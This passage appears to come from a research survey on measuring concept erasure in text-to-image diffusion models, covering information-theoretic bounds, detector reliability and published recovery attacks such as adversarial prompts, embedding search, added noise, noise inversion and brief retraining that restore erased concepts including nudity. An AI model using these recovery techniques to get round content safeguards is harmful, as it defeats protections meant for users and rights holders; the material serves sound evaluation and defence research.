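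Computer security researchers have run into the same problem. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) estimates how well an eavesdropper could identify the websites that someone visits over an encrypted connection. The estimate starts from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar one in its memory. With two labels and an unlimited amount of data, the error r of this classifier limits the Bayes error:

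e* ≥ ½ (1 − √(1 − 2r)).

If r were 0.45, the Bayes error would be at least 0.34, and the information at most 0.32 bits. Testers of edited models want this kind of upper bound, but it is valid only in the limit of infinite data. In the world with the table, the classifier is wrong half the time on any realistic sample, so the formula gives a Bayes error of one half when the true value is zero. *F-BLEAU* (2019) adds that no other method of estimating such leaks can be the fastest for all distributions, so choosing a method involves an assumption about the distribution.

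When only a few outputs are possible, however, each one turns up many times, and the tester can count how often it comes with each label. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that need no assumptions about the distribution. In one example, both the label and the output have two values and disagree 10 per cent of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a sharper one gives 0.52 to 0.55.

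They also give a formula for a sample size that is always enough. The table applies it to a binary label, requiring the estimate to be within 0.1 bits of the true value with 95 per cent confidence.

| Number of possible outputs | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 265,000 |
| 4 | 490,000 |
| 1,000 | 190 million |
| 1 million | 380 billion |
| 2⁶⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

These figures are pessimistic, and Stefani and colleagues say there is much room for improvement. Still, the number of samples needed grows slightly faster than the number of possible outputs, so this approach is feasible for a language model that can answer only A, B, C or D but not for an image model.

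A tester could reduce the possible outputs to two by replacing each picture with a detector's verdict, "airplane" or "no airplane". The interval would then be easy to calculate, but its upper end would apply only to the verdict, because the picture may contain any amount of further information about the prompt. The lower end would also apply to the picture, because by the data processing inequality the picture contains at least as much information about the prompt as the verdict does.

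### A limit that does not matter here

A well-known result appears to make things even worse. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that samples can't support a large lower bound on mutual information either. If a method gives a lower bound that is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every distribution, then from N samples (at least 50) it will almost always report no more than

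2 ln N + 5 nats.

The proof also relies on the absence of repeats. It takes a distribution over an enormous number of outcomes and replaces the rare ones with a smaller set of equally likely outcomes, just large enough that a sample of size N would probably contain no repeats among them. The new distribution has much less entropy, so it can carry less information, but a sample from it looks the same. A valid lower bound computed from the sample therefore has to hold for the new distribution too.

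With 100,000 samples the limit is 28 nats, or about 40 bits. Information about a yes-or-no label cannot exceed 1 bit, so the limit does not affect the airplane test. It would matter if the label were the whole prompt, chosen from 2⁶⁴ possible prompts. The pictures could then contain up to 64 bits of information about the prompt, and no method that makes no assumptions could confirm more than about 40 of them from that sample.

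McAllester and Stratos suggest measuring large amounts of information as the difference between two estimated entropies. Since each estimate may be too high, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. Using the classifier's loss avoids this problem in the airplane test, because the tester tosses the coin and so knows H(C) exactly.

### If attackers have limits too

One can reply that attackers face the same obstacles. Someone who has only labelled pictures can't learn the table with 2⁶⁴ entries any more than the tester can, so the information in it is useless to them. On this view, the tester should drop the claim that I(C;X) is small and claim only that no realistic attacker can guess the prompt much better than chance. This is a claim about usable information, and it assumes limits on both the attacker's training and the finished classifier.

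Part of this weaker claim can be proved. Suppose the tester draws up a list of K classifiers before generating the test pictures. The probability that any of their accuracies on n pictures differs from the true value by more than ε is at most

2K exp(−2nε²).

For a thousand classifiers, 53,000 pictures are enough to measure the accuracy of all of them to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. For a million classifiers, 88,000 pictures are enough. If no classifier scores above 51 per cent, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that none has a true accuracy above 52 per cent.

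However, the guarantee covers only the classifiers on the list, and an attacker may train a different one. Restricting attackers to the same type of network doesn't solve this problem. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the discriminator and the fresh classifier had the same architecture and training data, yet the discriminator reached 49 per cent accuracy and the fresh classifier 56. For classifiers outside the list, the tester can only report which designs failed, how much data they had and how much effort went into training them. Repeated failures by varied, well-trained classifiers are evidence that the information is gone, and much stronger evidence than the final score of the discriminator that guided the edit.

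The strength of that evidence also depends on what the attacker knows. CycleGAN's second generator could decode the hidden signal because it had trained alongside the first, and the holder of a watermark key can read marks that nobody else can detect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can generate as many labelled pictures as they like and keep training classifiers for years, with better designs than the tester had. For the watermark, there is a proof that efficient attackers without the key will fail, provided the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. That proof relies on how the code was constructed, and adversarial training provides no comparable construction on which to base a proof.

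## Could a perfect classifier still give the wrong answer about removal?

With unlimited pictures and the Bayes-optimal classifier, a tester could calculate I(C;X) exactly from the classifier's loss. But I(C;X) measures how much the pictures depend on the prompt, while a developer who erases "airplane" wants the airplanes to disappear. If the pictures don't depend on the prompt, I(C;X) is zero even if they still contain airplanes. I(C;X) can also be high when no airplanes remain, because the prompt can still strongly affect the pictures in other ways.

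### Airplanes without information, and information without airplanes

The earlier example of an edited model that draws an airplane in 30 per cent of its pictures, whatever the prompt, is a case of the first kind. I(C;X) is zero, so the model passes even with a perfect classifier.

Now suppose a model never draws an airplane. It answers every airplane prompt with a picture of birds, and also draws birds for 10 per cent of neutral prompts. Birds appear in 55 per cent of the test pictures, and the chance that a bird picture came from an airplane prompt is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the prompt. The other 45 per cent all came from neutral prompts, so they leave no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits, so the pictures carry 0.76 bits of information about the prompt. The perfect classifier guesses the prompt correctly 95 per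 cent of the time, and a tester who took this as a sign of failed erasure would reject the model even though it draws no airplanes.

Several erasure methods aim for this kind of substitution. In *EMMA*, a benchmark covering 206 concepts, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) describe how UCE makes "cat" behave like "animal" and MACE makes it behave like "sky". If MACE's redirection worked perfectly, a classifier could easily tell the resulting skies from the pictures for "a photo of an object", so the information would be close to 1 bit. Yet on prompts that named the erased object, MACE had the best removal score of the five methods they tested, with no sign of the object in 98.6 per cent of pictures. The method in *SPEED* (2025) turns Mickey Mouse into a generic human figure. Thirty crowd workers voted on whether it had visually erased Mickey and two other cartoon characters, and rated it about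 as successful as a competing method.

Fu and colleagues compare their criterion to demographic parity, a fairness rule that requires decisions to be independent of a protected attribute such as gender. A lender who approves 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women satisfies the rule, which does not require the lender to stop approving loans.

### When neutral prompts rarely show the concept

Fu and colleagues' answer to the 30 per cent case is that a well-chosen neutral prompt almost never produces the concept. This answer works only if it is true of the edited model. If the model produces the concept for a fraction r of neutral prompts, and the total variation distance between its outputs for neutral and concept prompts is ε, then the concept appears for at most r + ε of the concept prompts. The neutral rate r also affects how often the concept can appear when the information is small.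 With a neutral rate of zero, 0.01 bits allows airplanes in at most 2 per cent of pictures for airplane prompts. But a model that draws airplanes for 44 per cent of neutral prompts and 56 per cent of airplane prompts also has only about 0.01 bits.

For some concepts the neutral rate is far from zero. In Fuchi and Takagi's example, the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13 per cent of the time. An edit that made "nude model, an oil painting" give exactly the same pictures would reach zero information and still produce nudes at that rate. FADE's training would not lower that rate, because it does not penalise nudes in pictures from neutral prompts. "Person" would be harder still, and Wei and colleagues left it out of their list of objects partly because pictures of things like backpacks often include people.

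More distant neutral prompts create a different problem, because the two groups of pictures then differ in more than the concept. The prompt "a photo of the sky" may occasionally produce an airplane. "A bowl of soup" almost never would, but a classifier could then recognize the pictures from airplane prompts by any leftover sky, even if none contained an airplane.

### Labelling the picture instead of the prompt

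The obvious remedy is to label what each picture shows. Let A be 1 if the picture contains an airplane and 0 otherwise. If the picture settles the matter, H(A|X) is zero and

I(A;X) = H(A).

When A labels whether an image contains an airplane, a perfect classifier of A has zero loss for every model, edited or not. The information is 0.88 bits for a model that draws airplanes 30 per cent of the time, but zero for a model that never draws them and also for one that always does. Neither the loss nor the information therefore measures removal with such content labels. The useful quantity is the frequency of A = 1 for each kind of prompt.

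Experiments on erasure usually measure the share of images in which a ready-made classifier still finds the concept, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). That share depends on the rule for deciding that the concept is present, and the rules vary. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts nudity when a detector's score for any exposed body part exceeds 0.45. It counts an artist's style if the style is among the classifier's top ten predictions, but a church only if "church" is the top prediction. For five other objects, it uses a vision-language model's answer to a yes-or-no question.

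These rules can give different results for the same picture. A church behind a large truck might fail the top-answer rule and pass the yes-or-no question. The style classifier, which Wei and colleagues also use, has 129 style classes, so even a random ranking would put any given artist in the top ten about 8 per cent of the time.

Fuchi and Takagi count a concept as still present only if both a detector and a captioning model find it. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each model independently missed 20 per cent of the concepts still present, the combined test would miss 36 per cent.

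Someone also has to decide how far the concept extends. In *EraseBench*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" and then prompted for animals that should be gone (a kitten, a tabby, a Siamese and a British shorthair) and animals that should remain (a tiger, a cheetah, a lynx and a panther). They did the same for nine other objects. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised what the prompt asked for. Receler erases concepts by adding small layers to the network.

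| Model | Erased object | Synonyms and subtypes | Similar objects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

With Erased Stable Diffusion, about a quarter of the concept remains if only the name itself counts, and about half remains on prompts for synonyms and subtypes. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, since the edit targeted one word and may be less effective on the others. The last column shows a drawback of defining the concept broadly, which is that the edits also damage the model's ability to generate tigers and lynxes.

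Near the boundary, edited models also produce pictures that are hard to classify. Wei and colleagues found that after three methods erased "apple", the prompt "orange" tended to give orange-coloured pictures without the fruit's features. A person and a detector could easily disagree about whether such a picture shows an orange.

Labelling a prompt also takes judgement when the prompt describes the concept without naming it. Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match each description to one of five concepts. They always chose correctly for objects, but only 80 per cent of the time for artistic styles. A tester who used those style descriptions in the airplane-type test would have to set C to 1 for prompts that some readers would connect with a different artist.

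### Detectors on an edited model's pictures

A detector that works well on ordinary pictures may do worse on pictures from an edited model, which can contain half-formed objects and unusual mixtures. Wei and colleagues tested this by hand-labelling the objects in 200 pictures from each of four models. They scored how closely their labels matched those of three automatic systems by dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one. If a person listed a cat and a sofa and the detector found only the cat, the score would be 0.5.

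| Source of the pictures | ML-Decoder | ShareGPT4V | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| After MACE | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| After UCE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| After Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

ShareGPT4V, a captioning model, was the best of the three on the original model's pictures and the worst on all the others. The edits may not have caused the whole drop, because the edited models were also given prompts that described the object indirectly, while the original was given only prompts that named it. The score also covers every object in the picture and does not separate misses from false alarms, so it gives no error rate for the erased object alone. Still, the result shows that high accuracy on an unedited model is poor evidence of accuracy after an edit.

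This affects the evidence for FADE. The detector that found none of the erased objects was a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution photographs in ten classes. A network that must choose one of ten classes would normally mislabel a few of the 500 test pictures as the erased object, so a count of zero is a little surprising. The edited pictures might all have clearly shown something else, or they might have lacked the features this network relies on. Labeling a sample of the pictures by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

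A low count may also reflect limits that were there before the edit. When prompts named a brand's logo, Wei and colleagues' detector failed to find it in 57 per cent of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 32 per cent for artistic styles and 6 per cent for objects. Either the model had not drawn the named concept or the detector had missed it. A removal rate of 90 per cent therefore reflects a smaller change from the edit for logos than for objects.

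Human checks have sometimes supported the broad conclusions drawn from detectors. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five annotators labelled 2,000 pictures from each of ten methods for nudity and, like the automatic detectors, found the least in pictures from the paper's own method. In a much smaller check in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a majority of three raters recognised a cat in 18 of 20 pictures from the original model and in 1 of 20 after erasure with UCE. But a detector can rank methods correctly without giving an accurate removal rate. If it missed half of all cases for every method, for example, the ranking would still be correct.

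### What the classifier has learned to recognise

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes may be responding to something other than the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even under conditions that should make the concept easy to learn, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They study text models whose internal representation splits cleanly into features of the concept and features of some main task. A linear classifier can predict the concept's label perfectly from the concept's features alone, so other features cannot improve its accuracy.

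The classifier in the lemma maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples. A linear classifier trained for long enough with cross-entropy loss tends towards the same boundary when it can separate the classes. A few examples lie nearest the boundary of the classifier that uses only the concept's features. If the main-task features can also separate those examples by label, the maximum-margin classifier will use the main-task features too.

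Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with profession as the main task and gender as the concept. Suppose the representation gives each person a gender score and a profession score. The people nearest the boundary have the scores (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and everyone else's gender score is much further from zero. A classifier that uses only gender has a margin of 1. If it tilts towards profession by an angle θ, the margin becomes

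cos θ + 0.5 sin θ.

A small tilt barely lowers the cosine, while the sine grows in proportion to the angle, so some tilt always increases the margin. The classifier with the largest margin, 1.12, gives profession half as much weight as gender. Both classifiers label everyone correctly, so their accuracy doesn't show which features they use.

The difference matters when someone uses the classifier to remove the concept. Null-space projection, a common removal method, trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the classifier's direction from the representation, and repeats with a new classifier. The table shows how one step with the tilted classifier changes the representations of four people.

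| Gender and profession scores before | After one step |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| (−3, 0.5) | (−0.8, 1.6) |

The people in the last two rows have the same profession score before the step and opposite scores after it, only because their genders differ. A profession classifier that had ignored gender would now treat them differently. For the first two people, the step has deleted the profession score. The step has also failed to remove the concept, since the last two people's gender scores still have different signs.

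Kumar and colleagues then tested removal without imposing these assumptions. They used one artificial dataset and three real ones, including tweets of the kind Elazar and Goldberg had studied. In another of the real datasets, the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts a second, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They varied how often the main label and the concept label agreed, and started each test of null-space projection with a main-task classifier that had never learned to use the concept. Successful removal should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

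Instead, repeated projection destroyed the useful features. On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, the classifier ended up guessing at random unless the two labels were uncorrelated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial data where the labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, accuracy began to drop after several steps. By that point, changing only the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began.

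Adversarial training also failed to stop the main classifier from using the concept. It only reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words in the contradiction data, and on the other datasets it was not significantly better than ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues partly explain this with a theorem. A linear concept classifier can be equally inaccurate on a representation free of the concept and on one that contains some of it, while the second gives the main task a larger margin, so training may produce the second.

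On the contradiction data, the concept classifier's accuracy after adversarial training levelled off at a higher value when the concept and main-task labels were more strongly correlated. If the labels agree 80 per cent of the time, a classifier can reach 80 per cent accuracy from the main-task features alone, even if the concept's own features are completely gone. But a classifier that scores 80 per cent may also be using remaining concept features, so we can't tell from the score whether the removal worked.

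These results concern text representations and mostly linear classifiers, but the same ambiguity arises with pictures. Suppose 90 per cent of the pictures for airplane prompts show sky, and 10 per cent of those for neutral prompts do. If an edit removes every airplane but no skies, a classifier that recognises only sky is still right 90 per cent of the time, and the pictures still provide at least 0.53 bits of information about the prompt. Adversarial training would continue until skies were equally common in both groups. The classifier would then fail, but the training would also have removed skies that the developer may have wanted to keep.

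A classifier trained before the edit can fail even though the concept remains. If it learned to recognise airplanes by the sky around them, it would miss them after an edit that put every airplane in a hangar. A classifier trained after the edit could still find them, so a classifier's failure means little unless the tester says when it was trained and on which pictures.

Fu and colleagues' paired prompts, "an airplane in the sky" and "a photo of the sky", should both produce skies, which leaves the classifier little to use except the airplane. "A photo of an airplane" and "a photo of an object" are a weaker pair, because pictures of airplanes usually include the sky. For text, Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend pairs of examples that differ only in the concept, though they warn that the result depends on how varied the pairs are. A tester can find out what a classifier has learned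 by trying it on pictures that break the usual association, such as airplanes in hangars and empty skies, and reporting its accuracy on each group separately.

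## Does a clean result on ordinary prompts mean the model has lost the concept?

In most published experiments, it does not. Edited models that rarely drew a concept when the prompt named it often drew it when testers described it, searched for unusual inputs, or gave the model a half-finished picture. These results bear on claim (c), that no input and no brief retraining brings the concept back. But some tests give the model part of the concept, and without a suitable comparison they can make an edit look worse than it is.

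### Describing the concept without naming it

The mildest of these tests changes only the wording. For each of the 79 kinds of object in EMMA, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones, all avoiding the object's name. A long description of a dog, for instance, includes a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Wei and colleagues generated 30 pictures from each prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the object.

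| Model | Name | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE does better than UCE on prompts that name the object, but slightly worse on prompts that describe it. If neutral prompts never produced the object and the pictures were otherwise alike, MACE's pictures would contain 0.007 bits of information about whether the prompt named the object, and 0.17 bits about whether it gave a long description. A tester who used only names could not have predicted the larger figure, although SCORE claims that independence on one set of prompts extends to all prompts.

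The original model's results matter as much as the edited models'. When Wei and colleagues used long descriptions of celebrities as prompts, the original model produced a recognisable likeness in only 7.5 per cent of pictures, so a low rate after an edit is almost no evidence of what the edit did. For unsafe content, the original's rate on long descriptions was 39.4 per cent. MACE reduced that rate only to 34.5 per cent, although it cut the rate for named categories from 52.9 to 18.6 per cent.

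*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) attributes the problem to training that depends on particular prompts, and adds example pictures to the training to cover more of the concept. But an edit trained on pictures may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

### Seven methods under harder tests

Lu and colleagues went further, with seven erasure methods, ten objects, three artistic styles and more than 100,000 generated pictures. All the edits started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, they tested four methods:

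- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE repeatedly looks for text inputs that still produce the concept and edits the model to block them.
- STEREO also searches for such inputs, then trains the model against what it found.

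One test searched for a numerical input that, used in place of an ordinary word, would make the edited model draw the concept. Another searched for adversarial wording. In a third, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column gives the percentage for unrelated concepts that the edit should have left alone. The figures for 10 steps come from the preprint.

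| Method | Ordinary prompt | Numerical search | Adversarial wording | Original drew 5 steps | Original drew 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
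| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts the seven methods gave similar results, with the classifier recognising the concept in 0 to 4.4 per cent of pictures. Under the numerical search, the rate rose to 71.2 per cent for UCE but stayed at 0.6 per cent for gradient ascent. UCE's rate is close to a full recovery, because the classifier recognised the concept in only 78 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

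After gradient ascent or STEREO, which resisted recovery better, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about 52 per cent of pictures, compared with 70 to 75 per cent after the methods that were easier to get around. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on all the recovery tests just by damaging the model, which is a reason to report recovery results together with results on unrelated concepts.

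STEREO's results also depend heavily on the test. It produced the concept in none of the pictures made from ordinary prompts, and it resisted both searches. But when the original model drew the first ten steps, the concept appeared in 21.2 per cent of the finished pictures. STEREO had been trained to handle difficult text, but in this test the hint came from the partly drawn picture.

### Changing the noise

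Another test by Lu and colleagues keeps the ordinary prompt but adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the picture can differ more from what the model would usually produce. They tried several noise strengths and kept the picture that best matched the concept by CLIP score. The classifier recognised the concept in 21.9 per cent of these pictures for UCE and 27.7 per cent for Erased Stable Diffusion with the other layers edited.

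Choosing the best of several pictures raises the rate even if the extra noise has no effect. At UCE's ordinary rate of 4.4 per cent, at least one of seven independent attempts would show the concept 27 per cent of the time, so UCE's result is weak evidence that the noise matters. For the Erased Stable Diffusion edit, whose ordinary rate is 1.0 per cent, seven attempts would give only about 7 per cent, and the measured rate was four times that.

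More worryingly for anyone who relies on ordinary prompts, the preprint's results changed with the sampling procedure. The usual procedure adds no noise after the start, and with it UCE and the two Erased Stable Diffusion edits produced the concept close to 0 per cent of the time. With a standard alternative that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13 to 20 per cent of pictures. People who use Stable Diffusion often switch between such procedures, so a tester who reports that a concept is gone should specify the sampling procedure as well as the prompts and the guidance factor.

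The published version of the paper adds a test that steers the edited model with a concept classifier. The classifier learns to recognise the concept in half-finished pictures, and at each step the tester adjusts the picture to raise the classifier's score. Lu and colleagues recovered the concept in 45.6 per cent of pictures for UCE this way, and in 75.6 per cent when they also added noise. With both, they recovered it in 20.3 per cent for STEREO and only 4.1 per cent for gradient ascent. A classifier that training could fool on finished pictures may therefore still be useful as a guide during generation.

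### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

To explain these differences, Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit might work. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the picture. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept less probable even without a prompt, and may remove them altogether.

Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. A model's pictures for prompt c follow

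p(x|c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x),

where p(x) is the unprompted distribution and p(c|x) is the classifier contained in the model. Avoidance changes p(c|x), and destruction lowers p(x) wherever x shows the concept. The earlier edit that simply ignores the word "airplane" is a case of pure avoidance. It leaves p(x) alone, so the model can still draw every airplane it could draw before.

A direct way to check whether an edit has destroyed a concept would be to generate pictures without a prompt before and after the edit, and count how many show the concept. For a rare concept such as the tench, a freshwater fish that is one of the ten objects, it might take a very large number of pictures to find any.

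Lu and colleagues looked for indirect signs instead. If an edit has destroyed the concept but the prompt still guides the model towards it, the model should draw the nearest thing it can. They prompted models with the concept's name at increasing edit strengths. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures changed gradually and tended to settle on one consistent replacement. Under Erased Stable Diffusion, the pictures changed more abruptly and varied more, which is consistent with the prompt no longer guiding the model towards the concept.

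A model that consistently replaces a concept with something else may still contain the concept, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. After an edit that redirects "cat" to "sky", as MACE does, the model may produce a sky for every "cat" prompt and still keep everything it learned about cats.

The methods also don't divide clearly into two groups. Task Vector resisted the numerical search, but when Lu and colleagues covered part of van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the edited model filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. In one case the extra noise brought back a church after both input searches had failed. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the concept, much as a high classifier loss is, because a better search might have succeeded. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

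### Working backwards from a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues take an existing picture of the erased concept and work backwards through the edited model to look for starting noise from which it will reproduce that picture. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts (nudity, van Gogh's style and four kinds of object), though not every combination. The edited models reproduced the pictures well, generally with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels.

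A good reproduction alone would prove little, because the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can hold all of the picture's content. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also measure how probable the noise is. For pictures of the erased concept, they calculate how far the noise's probability typically is from that of ordinary random noise, then divide this by the same distance for pictures of unrelated things. A large ratio would mean that the edit had pushed the erased concept into improbable noise. The largest ratio was 2.49, for Erased Stable Diffusion and parachutes. Many ratios were similar to the unedited model's, and some were below 1, which means that the noise for the erased concept was typically closer in probability to ordinary noise than the noise for unrelated pictures was.

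These results show that the edits did not make the pictures much harder to reach than other pictures, but they don't show how often the model would draw the concept from random noise. The probability density of this kind of noise depends only on the sum of the squares of its numbers, so a starting point that leads to a church can have the same density as one that leads to a teapot, even if very few starting points lead to churches. Both groups of recovered noise were also very unusual. In one example with nudity as the erased concept, the average log probability for each group was more than ten standard deviations from the value for truly random noise.

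Rusanovsky and colleagues also took five pictures for each concept and found at least ten distinct, suitable starting points for every picture. Blocking individual starting points would therefore probably not keep the model from reproducing a given picture.

### Brief retraining

Testers can also change the weights. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects and five artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly retrained the edited models to bring the concepts back. They retrained in two ways, one using a few example pictures and the other reversing the training objective of Erased Stable Diffusion. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

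| Erasure method | Before the edit | After the edit | Retrained on example pictures | Retrained with reversed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

In timing tests with one of the objects, both kinds of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the objects but did not remove what the model had learned about them.

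That may be right, but neither kind of retraining is enough to establish it. The method based on example pictures, DreamBooth, was designed to teach image models new subjects, such as a particular person's dog, so it would presumably have some success with a concept the model had never seen. The results for artistic styles look more like new learning than recovery. CLIP's similarity score for Caravaggio's style was 0.23 before the edit, 0.10 after it, and 0.97 after retraining. If the model had only recovered its old ability, the score should have returned to about 0.23.

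Liu and Zhang leave unclear which network provides the training target for the reversed objective. Their notation gives the edited weights a different symbol from those in the target, which suggests that the target comes from the unedited model. In that case, the retraining copies the concept back from a model that still has it. Elsewhere, however, they describe the signals as coming from the edited model. If they ran the experiment that way, it is much stronger evidence that the concept was still in the edited model.

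Retraining unrelated to the concept would avoid both problems. Cheng and colleagues came close to this in the experiment described earlier, where further training on a random selection of other images brought back a style that Safe Self-Distillation had erased. If the new images contained none of that style, the model must have kept most of what it needed to draw it. People are likely to retrain a model for ordinary purposes once its weights are published, so an erased style could return this way without anyone trying to restore it.

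Liu and Zhang also propose a formal criterion, under which a concept is not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives the model any chance above zero of generating it. Hardly any image model could meet that standard. The starting noise can take any value, so the chance of generating an airplane is unlikely to be exactly zero even in a model trained without images of airplanes. A useful criterion has to specify a rate and how much retraining or searching the tester allows.

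### How much of the concept comes from the test?

A half-finished image of a church contains the outline of a church, so an edited model might complete it using only what it knows about other buildings. The same objection applies, to different degrees, to the numerical search, the guiding classifier and retraining on examples, because all three use information about what the concept looks like.

In Lu and colleagues' filling-in test, the model received a picture of the concept with part of it covered and had to fill the gap. The model edited by gradient ascent produced little that made sense there, yet the classifier still recognised the concept in 61.7 per cent of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model. The classifier scored the whole picture, so most of that score must have come from the part the tester supplied. Lu and colleagues therefore also measured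 how well the filled area alone matched the concept's name. On that measure the unedited model scored 29.5, the model edited with UCE 26.9 and the model edited with STEREO 22.7.

Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and looked for starting noise that would reproduce the jumble in a model with "church" erased. They then put the squares of the reproduction back in order. A classifier no longer recognised a church in the result, but its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10 per cent lower than the original photograph's. They see this as a sign that models generalise well enough to retain traces of erased concepts. It also shows that their procedure can carry some of a picture's content through a model even when the picture is in a form the model is unlikely to have learned as a church. The reproduction was poor, at 15 decibels,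 so the procedure's results do differ somewhat between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

The remedy is to run the same test on a model that never learned the concept. Let a be the rate at which the concept appears for the edited model, u the rate for the unedited model, and b the rate for the model that never learned it. The share of the original ability that remains, as far as this test can measure it, is

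(a − b) / (u − b).

For STEREO in the ten-step test, a is 21.2 per cent and u is 78 per cent. If b were zero, 27 per cent of the ability would remain. If b were 15 per cent, 10 per cent of the ability would remain, and if b were 21 per cent, almost none would. These values of b are only illustrations. The published comparisons use the unedited model as the reference, which gives u but not b.

The other edited models are a rough substitute for a model that never learned the concept. When the original model drew the first ten steps, the model edited by gradient ascent completed the concept in only 3.2 per cent of pictures, so those steps do not force the concept to appear. UCE's 62.1 per cent is therefore hard to explain unless much of the concept remained in its weights. STEREO's 21.2 per cent is less clear, because the gradient-ascent model was so damaged that it often failed to draw unrelated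 things, and an undamaged model that had never learned the concept might complete the picture more often.

Training a proper comparison model is expensive and requires deciding which pictures to leave out, as in the retraining example with Spiderman. A cheaper option would be to train two small models from scratch, one with the concept in its data and one without, then erase the concept from the first and run every test on both. The results might not hold for larger models, but they would show which tests make a model produce a concept it never learned.

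A tester could also keep the full-size model and change the concept to one the model never learned, such as an invented creature or a product designed after the developers collected the training data. If brief retraining taught the unedited model this new concept as quickly as it restored the erased one in the edited model, the speed of the return would not be evidence of leftover knowledge. The comparison is fair only if the two concepts are about equally hard to learn. A model that knows other dogs would learn a new breed much more easily than a new kind of machine unlike anything it knows.

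The tester also needs to check whether the edit damaged the model more broadly. If the edited model fails to finish pictures of airplanes, the tester can have the original model begin pictures of trains and see whether the edited model finishes those. If the edit removed only airplanes, the edited model should finish the trains about as often as the original does. If it fails with trains as well, its failure with airplanes may have little to do with how much of the airplane concept remains.

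## What can be tested or proved about information inside the network?

The tests so far examine a model's outputs. Someone with access to the weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a label from the activations. Most of this work concerns language models, and some of it includes proofs.

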